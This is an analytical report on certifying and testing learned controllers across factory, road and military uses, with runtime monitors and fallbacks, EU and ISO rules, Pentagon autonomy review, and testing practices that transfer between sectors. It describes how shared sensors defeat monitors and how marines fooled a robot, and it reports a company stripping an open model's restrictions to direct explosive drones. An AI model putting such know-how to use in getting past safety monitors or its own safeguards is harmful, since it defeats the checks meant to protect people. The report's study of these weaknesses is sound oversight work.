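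A shared sensor can make both controllers fail at once. Suppose the policy and the monitor use the same camera, which misses the dock edge in one approach out of 1,000. Each time that happens, the robot keeps walking and the monitor doesn't stop it. If the monitor had a separate sensor that failed independently at the same rate, both would miss the edge only once in a million approaches. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a filter and a planner can fail together in this way when they share a camera feed. Separate sensors can still fail together, as when steam blinds both a camera and a laser scanner, so one in a million is a best case.

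Different situations can look the same to all of a robot's sensors. For example, a dark strip on the floor might be a shadow or a gap. If the readings are identical, a monitor that lets the robot cross 90% of shadows will also let it walk into 90% of gaps. Wan and colleagues prove a general version of this for any monitor. A better sensor or a painted line along the edge can remove the problem, but better software cannot.

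Information also goes out of date. If a position reading is 0.3 seconds old, a robot moving towards the edge at 2 m/s is 60 centimetres closer to it than the monitor has calculated, which is six times the allowance for sensor error. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes giving each batch of commands an expiry time, after which the system withholds the batch unless a new check approves it.

Runtime assurance also depends on having a safe fallback action. The robot can safely lower itself to the floor on level ground, but on a staircase it might slide down onto the person below. One answer is to prepare several fallbacks. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) describes a filter that predicts the result of each fallback and chooses among those that stay safe. It failed less often in simulation than filters with a single fallback, and the researchers also ran it on a wheeled rover among pedestrians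 and on a quadcopter. The method still fails if every fallback is dangerous.

For some weapons, every available fallback is dangerous. A monitor that wrongly halts a ship's defensive gun once in 100 missile attacks may get the crew killed. A loitering munition that breaks off its attack still has a live warhead. It can fly home over friendly troops, dive into ground where there may be people, or circle until its battery runs out.

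A weapon's monitor can also check fewer things. It can check simply and reliably whether a munition is inside its permitted area and time, using a position, a clock and a map. But to check whether the vehicle below is a tank, it would need a target recogniser about as complex as the one it is monitoring, with the same verification problems.

### What the rules require of a learned component

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the new Machinery Regulation, contains the most specific of the rules and applies from January 20, 2027. It covers safety components, and safety systems built into machines, that rely on machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Their makers must use an outside assessor, which can examine a sample of the design, audit the company's quality system or check each unit. For example, a company can declare that its own ordinary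 light curtain conforms if it follows the listed standards, but it needs an outside assessor if it replaces the curtain with a camera and a self-evolving model.

Whether the rule applies to the factory robot depends on what protects people. If a conventional scanner stops the robot, the walking policy is not part of a safety function. But if a self-evolving balance controller protects people by making the robot kneel, the assessor has to examine that controller.

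Intertek (2025), a certification company, points out that the regulation does not define "self-evolving". The word suggests a machine that keeps learning in use, but most networks stop learning before sale, so a narrow reading would exempt nearly all of them. The regulation's reasons for putting a product in this group include missing standards and uncertain methods of risk assessment, which also apply to networks that no longer change. A cautious manufacturer will probably use an outside assessor either way.

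For machines that keep learning, the regulation forbids changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation. For example, a robot could learn a better grip, but it could not learn to let people come closer before it stops. Autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within a defined task and movement space. Their safety software must allow data on its safety decisions to be recorded, and the regulation requires that data to be kept for one year.

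The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, has already amended the Machinery Regulation. AI in machinery no longer has to meet the AI Act's technical requirements directly. Instead, the European Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The amendment changes neither the outside assessment nor the January start date. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, reports in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the regulation. For up to a year and a half, assessors may therefore have to judge learned safety functions against general requirements.

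ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published non-binding guidance on AI and functional safety in a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. The report sorts AI technology by whether engineers can assess it with existing safety standards, can assess it only with extra measures, or have no adequate way to assess it. It also considers how a machine uses the AI, which raises the least concern when engineers have separated the AI from the safety function. The two bodies have been drafting a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to add requirements.

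The performance levels for robots come from adding up the rates at which parts fail at random. A network's errors are not random in that way, because the same input produces the same mistake. A camera model that cannot detect a worker in a white coat against a white wall will miss that worker every time, so its failure rate depends on how often people wear white coats.

For road vehicles, the equivalent is ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification that ISO published in December 2024. It extends the existing standards on faults (ISO 26262) and on harm without a fault (ISO 21448) to AI components. A company that applied it to the taxi's pedestrian detector would first set a requirement, such as the distance at which the model must detect a partly hidden child. It would then decide what the training data must contain, check that the data contain it, test the model, and argue that the remaining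 errors are tolerable. It would also monitor the model on the road. ISO/PAS 8800 sets no general pass mark, but it makes the training data part of the safety evidence, which suits a component that learns its behaviour from data.

The Pentagon's directive requires tests that AI is robust "according to design requirements". It also applies the department's AI principles, which call for auditable methods and data sources and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Either a monitor with a fallback or a person with an off switch could provide that ability.

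### Retraining after approval

The Pentagon treats quick retraining as a required capability for a weapon, because an enemy who finds a decoy that works will use it until the software changes. Testers could give a programme images of a new decoy and time how long its engineers take to deliver a corrected recogniser. They should also rerun the old tests, since a rushed team may miss new mistakes. Limits on area and time can stay in a separate monitor, so engineers don't have to revisit them for each new recogniser.

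Vehicle rules focus on the update process. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, requires manufacturers to have a software update management system, which an authority must audit and certify for no more than three years at a time. Manufacturers must record which vehicles and software versions each update affects and assess whether the update changes anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer must return to the authority before releasing it. Manufacturers must also protect updates from tampering, and if an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must return to the earlier version or a safe state.

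This suits a company that sends new software to thousands of identical cars every few weeks, because no authority could repeat its track tests that often. But a well-documented update can still be bad. In the United States, where the rules are different, Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after every car had received a software fix for the problem. Updates to learned models are also harder to assess. An engineer can often tell which functions an edited line of code affects, but retraining a pedestrian detector to handle snow could change how it performs on a sunny street.

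Factories take the strictest approach. Under Part 2 of ISO 10218, an integrator who changes a robot application in a way that affects safety has to assess the risk and validate the application again. This is reasonable when the change is a new gripper every year or two and people work within reach of the arm, but it becomes expensive with frequent retraining. If validating one robot takes an engineer two days and a factory retrains 40 robots every month, validation takes 960 days a year, or more than four full-time engineers. To avoid this expense, a factory may keep using an old controller with known faults.

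The integrator can avoid much of the retesting by keeping the protective functions separate from the policy. If the stop and its sensors are unchanged, the integrator mainly has to confirm that the new policy still meets the assumptions behind them, such as the robot's top speed or load. The retrained policy still needs testing for its own faults, such as dropping parts.

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the legal duties of a manufacturer. A substantial modification is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk so much that the machine needs further protective measures. An update that the manufacturer planned for in its original risk assessment does not count. A factory that retrains its robots on its own data, without the manufacturer's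 involvement, could therefore become responsible for showing that they are safe.

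## Which rules apply when one controller has civilian and military uses

A factory that retrains its robots still uses them for factory work, but a buyer can also move a controller into a different line of work, where other rules replace some of the original ones.

Suppose a company sells a wheeled robot with one arm. A single learned controller drives the wheels and moves the arm, and it includes a model that recognises people in camera images. Factories buy the robot first. Then a delivery firm uses it on public roads, and an army base uses it to carry supplies. The base later mounts a gun on it to guard the perimeter.

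### Where each set of rules stops

| Rules | What they leave out | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons | Whether the machine is a weapon |
| ISO 10218-1 | Non-industrial robots, with military robots among the examples | The kind of work |
| US vehicle safety standards | Vehicles made for the US armed forces and sold directly to them under contract specifications | The buyer and the contract |
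| EU vehicle type approval | Vehicles built or adapted for use only by the armed services | The intended users |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Weapons, and machinery specially designed and built for military or police purposes | The purpose of the design |
| EU AI Act | AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | The purpose of the sale or use |

The same purchase can be military under one of these rules and civilian under another. If the Army buys ten delivery robots from a dealer's stock, the maker has already certified them to the US vehicle standards, but those standards do not apply if the Army orders the robots directly from the maker to its own specification. The Machinery Regulation covers ordinary warehouse robots even when a European army buys them, because they were not designed specially for military purposes.

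The AI Act exempts systems that are exclusively for military use, so if a company sells one controller to factories and to an army, the Act still covers the factory sales. It also covers a military system that someone later uses for a civilian purpose, even temporarily.

The ISO exclusion depends on what the robot does, so an arm that paints lorries in an army depot would normally count as an industrial robot. Makers of military robots can also choose to apply the standard's safety principles, according to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary by the American standards body ANSI.

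No American rule in the table covers an unarmed robot built to order for the US Army, but the military's general rules fill most of that gap.

### From the factory to the road to the base

The integrator judges the evidence for factory use. Part 2 of ISO 10218 covers the arm as installed, and separate standards for driverless trucks and mobile robots cover the wheeled base.

On American roads, the rules depend on the robot's shape and speed. NHTSA has long held that an unusually shaped vehicle with a top speed of 20 mph or less is not a motor vehicle, so a slow sidewalk robot faces only state and city rules, which often cap its weight and speed. A faster robot must meet the federal standards or get an exemption, as Nuro did for its delivery van, and its maker is the first to judge the evidence that it meets them. In the European Union, if the robot counts as a goods vehicle, a national authority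 judges the evidence before the robot is sold.

Some of the factory evidence still applies on the road. The brakes and relays should fail at similar rates, with an allowance for rain and cold. The record of recognising people is harder to reuse. Suppose the model misses one in 100,000 people in high-visibility vests and one in 1,000 people in ordinary clothes. If 98% of the people it encounters in the factory wear vests, it misses about one in 34,000 overall. On a street where 1% wear vests, it misses about one in 1,010.

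If the factories had recorded results separately for people with and without vests, the delivery firm could have predicted this just by changing the proportions. If they kept only a single overall figure, it is nearly useless on the street. Neither kind of record helps with children, because no children came into the factories.

On the army base, Directive 3000.09 does not apply to the supply robot because it is unarmed. Military Standard 882E still applies, so the programme has to rate hazards such as the robot running over a soldier in the dark. Manual 5000.101 covers systems that use AI, armed or not, so the Army's operational testers judge the evidence. Federal workplace-safety rules exempt uniquely military equipment and operations, but they protect the department's civilian staff in work comparable to private industry, including supply services.

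The delivery record is more useful here than the factory record because the base has roads, junctions and pedestrians. But testers can learn little from the delivery record about driving without lights or with satellite navigation jammed.

The gap could arise in practice if the base bought three robots out of its maintenance budget, because without a formal programme it may be nobody's job to write a test plan.

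### An armed sentry, first against drones and then against people

Once the base mounts a gun on the robot, the robot is part of a weapon system and the testing rules in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) apply. The directive's flow chart uses four questions to determine whether the three senior officials must also approve the weapon. The table applies the questions to two versions of the sentry, both with a human supervisor who can stop the gun.

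| Question | Sentry that picks and shoots attacking drones | Sentry that picks and shoots people |
|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier approval cover it, or is it only for targets that an operator selects? | No | No |
| Does it defend a staffed base, or a crewed vehicle or ship, against sudden or massed attack, and fire only at materiel? | Yes, so no senior review | No, because people are not materiel |
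| Does it defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and fire only at materiel? | Not needed | No |
| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel? | Not needed | No, so senior review |

Small changes in the plan can change whether the sentry needs review. If an operator selects every drone, the sentry is semi-autonomous and needs no review. If it only jams drones, it needs no review even without a supervisor. A camera drone that hovers near the fence for an hour is a harder case, because the base-defence exemption covers time-critical or saturation attacks and this is arguably neither. A sentry that decided by itself to shoot the drone down would probably need review.

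The Army approves an exempt sentry through its ordinary purchasing process, which is under pressure to go faster. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a September 28 memo that sets up a shared store of hazard assessments and approved safety measures for counter-drone weapons and requires officials to treat delays as operational risks. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a revised version, dated November 5, requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force.

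The shared store should save work on hazards that belong to the gun, such as a misfire. It will help less with hazards that depend on where the bullets land, because a miss that falls in empty desert at one base could hit houses at another. The reporting rule is more worrying because an official who refuses a request now creates a record with a risk attached, which makes approval the easier choice.

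A sentry that picks human targets needs the senior review even if it fires only tear gas, because the non-lethal exemption covers only materiel. A commander would also need specific approval to use an approved anti-drone sentry against intruders. If the deputy secretary waived the review, the department would have 30 days to send Congress an unclassified notice giving its reasons and the waiver's expected length, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence authorisation act.

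The base could avoid the review by having an operator select each target, but a general class of targets does not count as a "specific target group" under the directive's definitions. An order to engage anyone with a rifle inside the fence would therefore make the robot an autonomous weapon, while an order to engage the three people now at the north gate would not. If those three run among some sheds and one person comes out, it is unclear whether the operator has selected that person. Just Security describes the same problem with a tank formation that scatters before a drone swarm reaches it.

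Very little of the earlier evidence supports the use of the gun, and some of it could mislead. The factories wanted the robot to stop whenever something might be a person, so the maker set the model to flag any object with at least a 5% chance of being one. Suppose the robot passes 1,000 objects at night, 10 of them people and the rest bushes, foxes and parked bicycles. If it flags all 10 people and a tenth of the other objects, 99 of its 109 flags are wrong. Those errors would only make a factory robot pause briefly, but they would give a sentry that shoots at people 99 wrong targets.

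Raising the threshold would make the detector miss more intruders. Even a perfect person detector cannot distinguish an attacker from a lost contractor, and the factory data did not include that distinction.

Intruders will also look for whatever the model handles badly. Paul Scharre has described a DARPA exercise in which marines got past a robot trained to recognise people walking. Some somersaulted towards it, and others hid under a cardboard box.

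### Where the rules lose sight of the controller

In these examples, someone always knew that the use had changed. That is less likely in three situations, and real cases from 2025 and 2026 come close to two of them.

A developer may not know where its software will end up. In June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. According to Just Security, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could adjust its path after losing its radio signal, pick out targets by camera and detonate on impact. Footage from the drones showed the display of ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that hobbyists started for model aircraft. Its licence lets anyone use and change the code, so its developers had no say in the attack.

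Little is publicly known about how Ukraine tested the drones. Its engineers reportedly trained the recognition software on Soviet bombers in an aviation museum. The museum would have given them clear pictures of the right shapes, but without smoke or decoys.

A company that knows its buyer can try to limit the use by contract, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did with the Pentagon. A January 2026 policy required vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and in February and March the Pentagon took what the association calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company. The dispute was over permission rather than testing, and a use can be lawful even if nobody has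 tested the model for it.

The buyer may also retrain a civilian model. One concern in Gallego's letter (2026) was the adaptation of commercial and open-source AI. The Army's test plan has to describe the model's training data, but developers often release open models without that data. Testers would then know what data the Army added but not what the model was trained on before.

In August 2025 the Army awarded agreements worth about $15.5 million in total to Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI to fit commercial self-driving systems to its Infantry Squad Vehicle, a light open truck. Forterra has also worked with the vehicle maker Kalmar on driverless tractors for freight yards. As long as the Army trucks carry no weapons, they fall under the Army's general testing and safety rules rather than the directive.

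Scout AI has gone further with a civilian model. The company removed the restrictions from a large open-source model and, in a demonstration that became public in February 2026, used it to direct a self-driving vehicle and explosive drones that found and destroyed a truck. This is very weak evidence of reliability, because by the formula used earlier for missile launches, one success in one trial supports a claim of only 5% reliability at 95% confidence.

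The remaining case is a weapon added in the field. If soldiers bolt a rifle to a supply robot, the directive and the duty to carry out a legal review both apply. But tests and exercises do not count as fielding, so the unit could fire the rifle on a range without approval and would break the rule only when it put the robot on guard duty. The rule is clear enough, but it depends on the unit reporting what it has done.

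The maker's tests would not cover a rifle mounted on the arm. Suppose the controller learned to move the arm with loads of up to 5 kg, which weigh about 49 newtons. A rifle on automatic fire pushes back with an average force of roughly 60 newtons, in sharp pulses that were absent from the controller's training, so the arm's aim could wander with each shot.

### Approving the component or the whole system

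One proposed remedy is to regulate the controller itself, whatever machine it is installed in. If 50 integrators buy the same controller, each tests its own installation, and they may not have access to the training data that would reveal a flaw common to all 50. CSIS makes a related argument for treating targeting software as a weapon. Just Security also expects definitions based on a single weapon to become harder to apply as weapons become parts of larger networks.

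American regulators certify aircraft engines separately from the aircraft, which is a precedent for regulating a component on its own. Congress has also begun to regulate AI components for the military. Basumallik and colleagues describe a section of the 2026 defence act that requires security standards for contractors that develop or host AI, covering dangers such as poisoned data and tampering. The same act bans some foreign AI products, including DeepSeek, because of where they come from rather than how well they work.

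The opposing view is that only the whole system in its actual use can be judged. ISO applies this view to robot arms by reserving the word "collaborative" for applications. The robot in our example also supports it. Its controller missed 33 times as many people on the street as in the factory, and a setting that protected workers would have been deadly on a gun. A certificate for the controller might do harm if the next buyer took it as approval for their own use.

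Much of the disagreement is about whether measurements of a component still hold when its use changes. Measurements of an engine's thrust and fuel consumption hold within limits of temperature and altitude that engineers can write down. Nobody can write a complete list of limits for a learned controller. That is a strong reason not to approve a controller for every use, but it doesn't justify letting the maker sell it without any evidence.

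Car parts suppliers already have a workable compromise. ISO 26262 lets a supplier develop a part without knowing which vehicle it will go into, as a *safety element out of context*. The supplier states its assumptions about the vehicle, and the carmaker has to check that they hold. For our controller, the assumptions might be that everyone nearby is an adult, that the area is lit, that the arm carries no more than 5 kg, and that nobody is trying to fool the cameras. The delivery firm would see that there are children on the street. The base would see that intruders at its fence may try to fool the cameras, and a unit mounting a rifle would find that the recoil exceeds the load limit. The method fails if the supplier makes an assumption without noticing it, or if the buyer doesn't read the list, which a unit improvising in the field may not do.

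Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to have one department-wide framework for assessing its AI models by June 2027, with the level of scrutiny set by "ultimate use case-based risk". Congress did not define that phrase or set any performance threshold. The department has until January 2028 to finish assessing its major AI systems, which are those with at least 500 users a year, excluding systems used only for research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems, in the most consequential uses, may have only a few users. For example, a sentry robot used by 40 trained guards would fall below the 500-user threshold.

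## Which testing practices transfer between military and civilian regulators

When the robot in the earlier example moved from a factory to a street and then to an army base, much of its test evidence stopped applying. Testing methods transfer better than test evidence. Engineers have shared them between armed forces and civilian industry for decades, and how well each has worked in its new setting has depended largely on whether its assumptions still held.

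### Three past transfers

Carmakers adopted failure mode and effects analysis from the US military. An engineer lists a machine's parts, how each could fail and how each failure would affect the whole machine. A brake, for example, could have a worn pad, a broken wire or a stuck valve. The military developed the method in the 1940s and wrote it up as a procedure in 1949, according to IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*. A Navy standard followed in 1974, and the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) replaced it with a version for the whole department.

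Accounts differ on how failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) reached the car industry. Some credit Ford with creating it in 1977, but *75 Years of FMEAs* (Barsalou, 2024) notes that Ford and Toyota were both using it before then. Chrysler, Ford and General Motors released a joint manual in 1993. *Why SAE J1739?* (Carlson, McCullen and Miller, 1995) explains why the three companies soon replaced it with a standard from SAE, the automotive engineers' society.

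Failure mode and effects analysis only requires that engineers can list the parts and the ways they fail, and a valve sticks in much the same way on a lorry as on a destroyer. Carmakers changed the scoring. They rated each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and how likely it is to escape detection before the car reaches a customer, then multiplied the three numbers. A broken brake wire might score 9 × 2 × 6 = 108 and a rattling panel 3 × 9 × 4 = 108, although only the broken brake wire can kill someone. In 2019 the American and German car industries replaced the multiplication with a table that puts severity first.

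Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) later returned to the military as a civilian standard. The Pentagon cancelled its standard in 1998, and an SAE standard now combines the military and car versions, according to PTC's *SAE ARP 5580 FMEA Standard*. FMEA is much less useful for a learned controller, which can mistake a lorry for a tank even when every part is working.

The second transfer went from industry to the military. The Pentagon had tried for more than 20 years to rely less on its own specifications, with only modest success, according to GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1994). In a June 1994 memo, Defense Secretary William Perry told the department to prefer commercial standards and performance specifications, which state what a product must do and leave the method to the maker. Programmes needed a waiver to use most military specifications. He argued that companies making civilian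 and military goods together would lower costs and enlarge the industrial base.

The Pentagon's reform of its standards covered more than 30,000 specifications, including the kind that led to 700-page contracts for chocolate-chip cookies. Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996) reported that the Pentagon expected to save nearly $1 billion a year. A Pentagon paper, *Embracing World Class Standards*, reported that staff had screened every document and cancelled or inactivated more than 4,000.

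The policy assumed that civilian buyers wanted roughly what the military wanted. That holds for products such as cookies, but less well for computer chips. Manufacturers typically guarantee ordinary commercial chips from 0 to 70°C, while the traditional military range is −55 to 125°C, and a commercial standard has little reason to cover temperatures that few commercial customers meet. McNally (1998), an Air Force officer who worked in contracting, supported the policy's aim but thought the department had been overzealous in banning military specifications. A later review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found positive results in many areas, but not in standards for materials and processes. Autonomous machines raise the same problem as chips, because civilian standards have little reason to cover jamming and decoys.

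The third transfer was the safety case, which spread from British industry and defence to vehicles. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case to a regulator, and Britain made this compulsory in 1992. The Ministry of Defence also began requiring safety cases for its equipment. UL 4600 and the European and UN rules later applied the approach to automated vehicles.

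A safety case works only if its writers look hard for dangers and a competent outsider can reject it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after a fuel leak, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but in 2009 a review led by Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The review found that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger. Britain then set up the Military Aviation Authority, which is part of the defence ministry but separate from the people who buy and fly aircraft. Reviewers could make the same assumption about a robotaxi with millions of uneventful miles.

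A safety case also needs a risk threshold that someone other than the developer has set. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that society should first decide how much risk it will accept, and that the safety case should then show that the system meets that threshold. They criticise Google DeepMind for using safety cases to produce the threshold. A company that sets its own threshold can choose one its system already meets. Directive 3000.09 sets no numerical threshold, so a weapon's safety case would have the same weakness unless the department set one.

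### Civilian practices the military could use

Nobody can list every situation a machine might meet, so testers can sample from a declared set of conditions, called an *operational design domain*. According to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), car engineers widely use classification trees to cover those conditions. A tree divides them into branches, such as weather, road type and other traffic, and testers combine one choice from each.

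*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) considers this approach for AI agents that help commanders plan and assign tasks. It identifies two obstacles. Engineers can describe road conditions fairly well in advance, but military conditions are hard to describe that way, and an adversary is trying to defeat the system.

For a munition, the problem is smaller if testers separate the conditions by who controls them. The commander chooses the area, the time and the type of target. Nobody controls the weather, but testers know its usual range. The enemy chooses the jamming and the decoys. Testers can declare a domain for the commander's choices and the weather, but for the enemy's choices they can only record what they tried. "Tested against smoke and two types of jammer" is a more useful entry than "works under jamming".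 Richard and colleagues also propose that evidence have expiry conditions and a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Evidence about jamming could expire when the enemy fields a new jammer.

*Scenario libraries* are collections of situations that testers replay in simulation or on a track. A fixed library goes out of date as an enemy adapts, so software that searches for new scenarios may transfer better. The software might start with 50 versions of a pedestrian crossing the road, keep the ten in which the car came closest to a collision, change them slightly and run them again. Over many rounds, it builds a collection of near misses without engineers having to devise each one.

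In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) describe one such tool, OpenSBT, which researchers validated on automatic emergency braking with the car-parts company DENSO. They argue that the same search could test a drone by looking for the jamming or spoofing that sends it furthest off course. Nobody has yet validated the tool under those conditions, and like any simulation, it would cover only the jamming that someone had programmed in.

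*Audits of the developer's safety management* are based on the assumptions that a company with good procedures will usually make good decisions and that the company remains in charge of the product. The first assumption is as reasonable for a missile maker as for a carmaker. The second is often wrong for military systems, because a unit may use a system far from its maker and need to change it quickly. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a report on testing AI for the Department of the Air Force, found that operational units had no trained people or equipment to monitor, retrain or recertify a model. If units took on that work, auditors would have to examine them as well as the contractor.

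*Mandatory incident reporting* is already partly in place. The US military requires units to report accidents that kill or injure people or damage equipment, and it generally keeps what witnesses tell safety investigators out of disciplinary cases so that they speak freely. The rules exclude damage caused directly by enemy action, however. If a jammed munition strikes the wrong lorry, it is unclear whether that is an accident or enemy action, and the unit might have reasons to blame the enemy. The Senate's draft repository could avoid this problem by collecting both failures and near misses.

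Reporting also depends on someone noticing the incident. A taxi that hits a person is still there afterwards with its recordings, but a loitering munition destroys its log when it explodes. It would have to transmit the important parts first, and a jammer might block the transmission. Reports from exercises, where engineers can recover the munition, will usually be more complete than reports from combat.

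### Military practices that civilian regulators could use

Independent operational testing would give vehicle regulators evidence that the manufacturer did not choose. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, describe the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation as a safety net that reports independently on unproven or ineffective weapons. Both men once ran the office, so they are not entirely neutral. However, the cameras on Austin's school buses, which belonged to neither Waymo nor the regulator, support their case.

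The Pentagon can get access to a system by requiring it in the purchase contract. A road regulator does not buy the vehicles, so it would need legal authority instead. An easy first step could be to require every robotaxi operator to publish its mileage, which outside researchers need to calculate crash rates.

Some testing is also harder when the tester is independent of the maker. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) found that many methods from AI research do not suit Pentagon purchases because one organisation builds the system and another tests it. A civilian test office would have the same problem, so it would need either the maker's training data and model or methods that work without them.

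*Red teams* attack a system to find its weaknesses, on the assumption that somebody wants it to fail. In 2023 the Pentagon's test office was using them against computer networks, and it told the National Academies' committee that it intended to examine attacks on AI too. Few people attack factory robots, but activists have disabled robotaxis with traffic cones, and thieves might want to stop a delivery robot. A red team could spend two weeks trying to immobilise a robotaxi with equipment from a hardware shop.

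Regulators would have to define "red team", because Khlaaf and Myers West point out that AI companies have changed its meaning. The companies use it for a team that probes a model for harmful outputs, whereas in computer security a red team stages an attack to learn whether an organisation detects and responds to it. At a robotaxi company, a staged attack would also measure how long control room staff take to notice that 30 cars have stopped.

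Trials with typical users under stress are probably the easiest military practice for civilian regulators to adopt. Both rely on people to supervise machines, and a supervisor who approves nearly everything has in effect left the decision to the machine. Richard and colleagues summarise research showing that people pay less attention to a system as it becomes more reliable, and that the time available to intervene is one of the best predictors of whether a remote supervisor succeeds.

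Testing remote assistants matters on the road because they can misinform a car, as when a Waymo assistant wrongly told one that a school bus was not signalling. A tester could hide two recordings of buses among the real questions in each shift. A wrong answer would harm nobody because the recordings would not control a real car. After 30 shifts the assistant would have given 60 answers while tired, bored or busy, enough to support 95% reliability at 95% confidence if all were right. Showing 59 recordings in a row would be a poor test, since the assistant would soon guess what the tester wanted.

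### Practices that transfer badly

| Practice | Assumption behind it | Where the assumption fails | What remains useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on contact force | Nobody wants the machine to hurt anyone | A weapon aimed at a person | Protecting crews who load and repair the weapon |
| Accumulated mileage | Future conditions will resemble past ones | An enemy who changes them | Measuring wear in engines and brakes |
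| Public incident reports | Most readers want the machine to be safe | Readers who want to defeat it | Reports to other units and cleared auditors |
| Stopping when in doubt | A stopped machine is harmless | A munition in flight, or a ship's gun under attack | Unarmed vehicles on a base |

Public reports warn users and let outsiders check the authorities. The military can warn its users through classified channels, but outside checks require people with security clearances, such as GAO's auditors or congressional staff, who are willing to press the department. Secrecy also need not be permanent or total. Britain published the Haddon-Cave review, which describes the Nimrod's fuel and hot-air systems in detail, three years after the crash.

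Stopping is different because what matters is whether a machine has a safe stopped state. A crewed aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, whether it belongs to an airline or an air force, and a humanoid factory robot falls over if its power fails. Sofia and colleagues observe that many civilian systems halt outside their tested conditions, while military users often prefer a system that keeps working with reduced abilities, since doing nothing can lose the mission. They want the software to adjust how much risk it accepts as conditions change.

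A supply robot with one of its two cameras blinded might stop if it is carrying paper but continue slowly if it is carrying blood to a wounded soldier. This is sensible, but it means testers have to examine the robot at each risk setting and check that it never uses the higher-risk setting when carrying paper.

### The argument over shared standards

The National Academies' committee recommended that the Air Force adapt testing practices from industry. It used self-driving cars as its case study because, like some Air Force programmes, they put AI into a machine that can kill people. Some car companies record the moments when the software disagrees with a human driver, retrain the software on them, and test the new version in old and new conditions. The Air Force, by contrast, traditionally finished developmental testing before starting operational testing, which works better for aircraft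 than for software that changes every month.

The committee also concluded that the Air Force could not use commercial tools without modifying them. Many are designed for a constant, fast connection to a data centre, which a forward base in wartime may not have. The committee complained that the Pentagon's test office had issued no formal guidance on AI as of 2023, but Manual 5000.101 has since provided some.

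Sofia and colleagues are more optimistic. They start from civilian engineering and ask what each method still lacks before anyone can trust it in combat. Their employer, the German research institute fortiss, maintains OpenSBT and some of the other tools they recommend, so they have an interest in the answer, although they say where the tools remain untested.

Khlaaf and Myers West fear that adopting the AI industry's own evaluations, such as general benchmarks and red-teaming, will lower military standards. They consider these evaluations a poor guide to performance in a specific military task, and contrast them with aviation, where an authority certifies a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. They support established safety engineering for both military and civilian systems, and warn that a weaker standard in either field could spread because each can set precedents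 for the other.

One reply is that the established methods also have trouble with neural networks, since adding up the failure rates of parts is a poor way to estimate a recogniser's mistakes. Khlaaf and Myers West hold that AI systems must still meet the established thresholds, so a system that cannot be shown to meet them would have to wait. This position is consistent, but it would keep many learned systems out of service, possibly including some that are safer than what they replace. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject human performance as a threshold, because AI fails in different ways from people. Vehicle regulators do use a human threshold, the competent and careful driver. A military version, such as a competent and careful soldier, would be easier to explain than a numerical threshold, but it would miss errors no soldier would make.

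*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls for institutions to separate civilian and military staff, models, computing infrastructure and funding. One reason is that civilian objects can become lawful targets under the Geneva Conventions' Protocol I if they contribute effectively to military action. Sharing a data centre or laboratory could create more of this risk than sharing a written test method, which creates little.

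US policy has already separated some national security testing from civilian testing. Under President Biden, the government sent frontier AI models to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian body, for voluntary testing. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz, Nguyen explains that NSPM-11 brings national security testing in-house and makes assurance a term of the contract. Horowitz sees more continuity than change in the policy itself and mainly doubts whether people will trust the administration to carry it out.

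Officials who worry about speed object to testing requirements regardless of their source. The Pentagon justified its new Autonomous Warfare Command by saying that its purchasing system was not keeping pace with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). The concern is valid because a drone that arrives a year late may face countermeasures that did not exist when engineers designed it.

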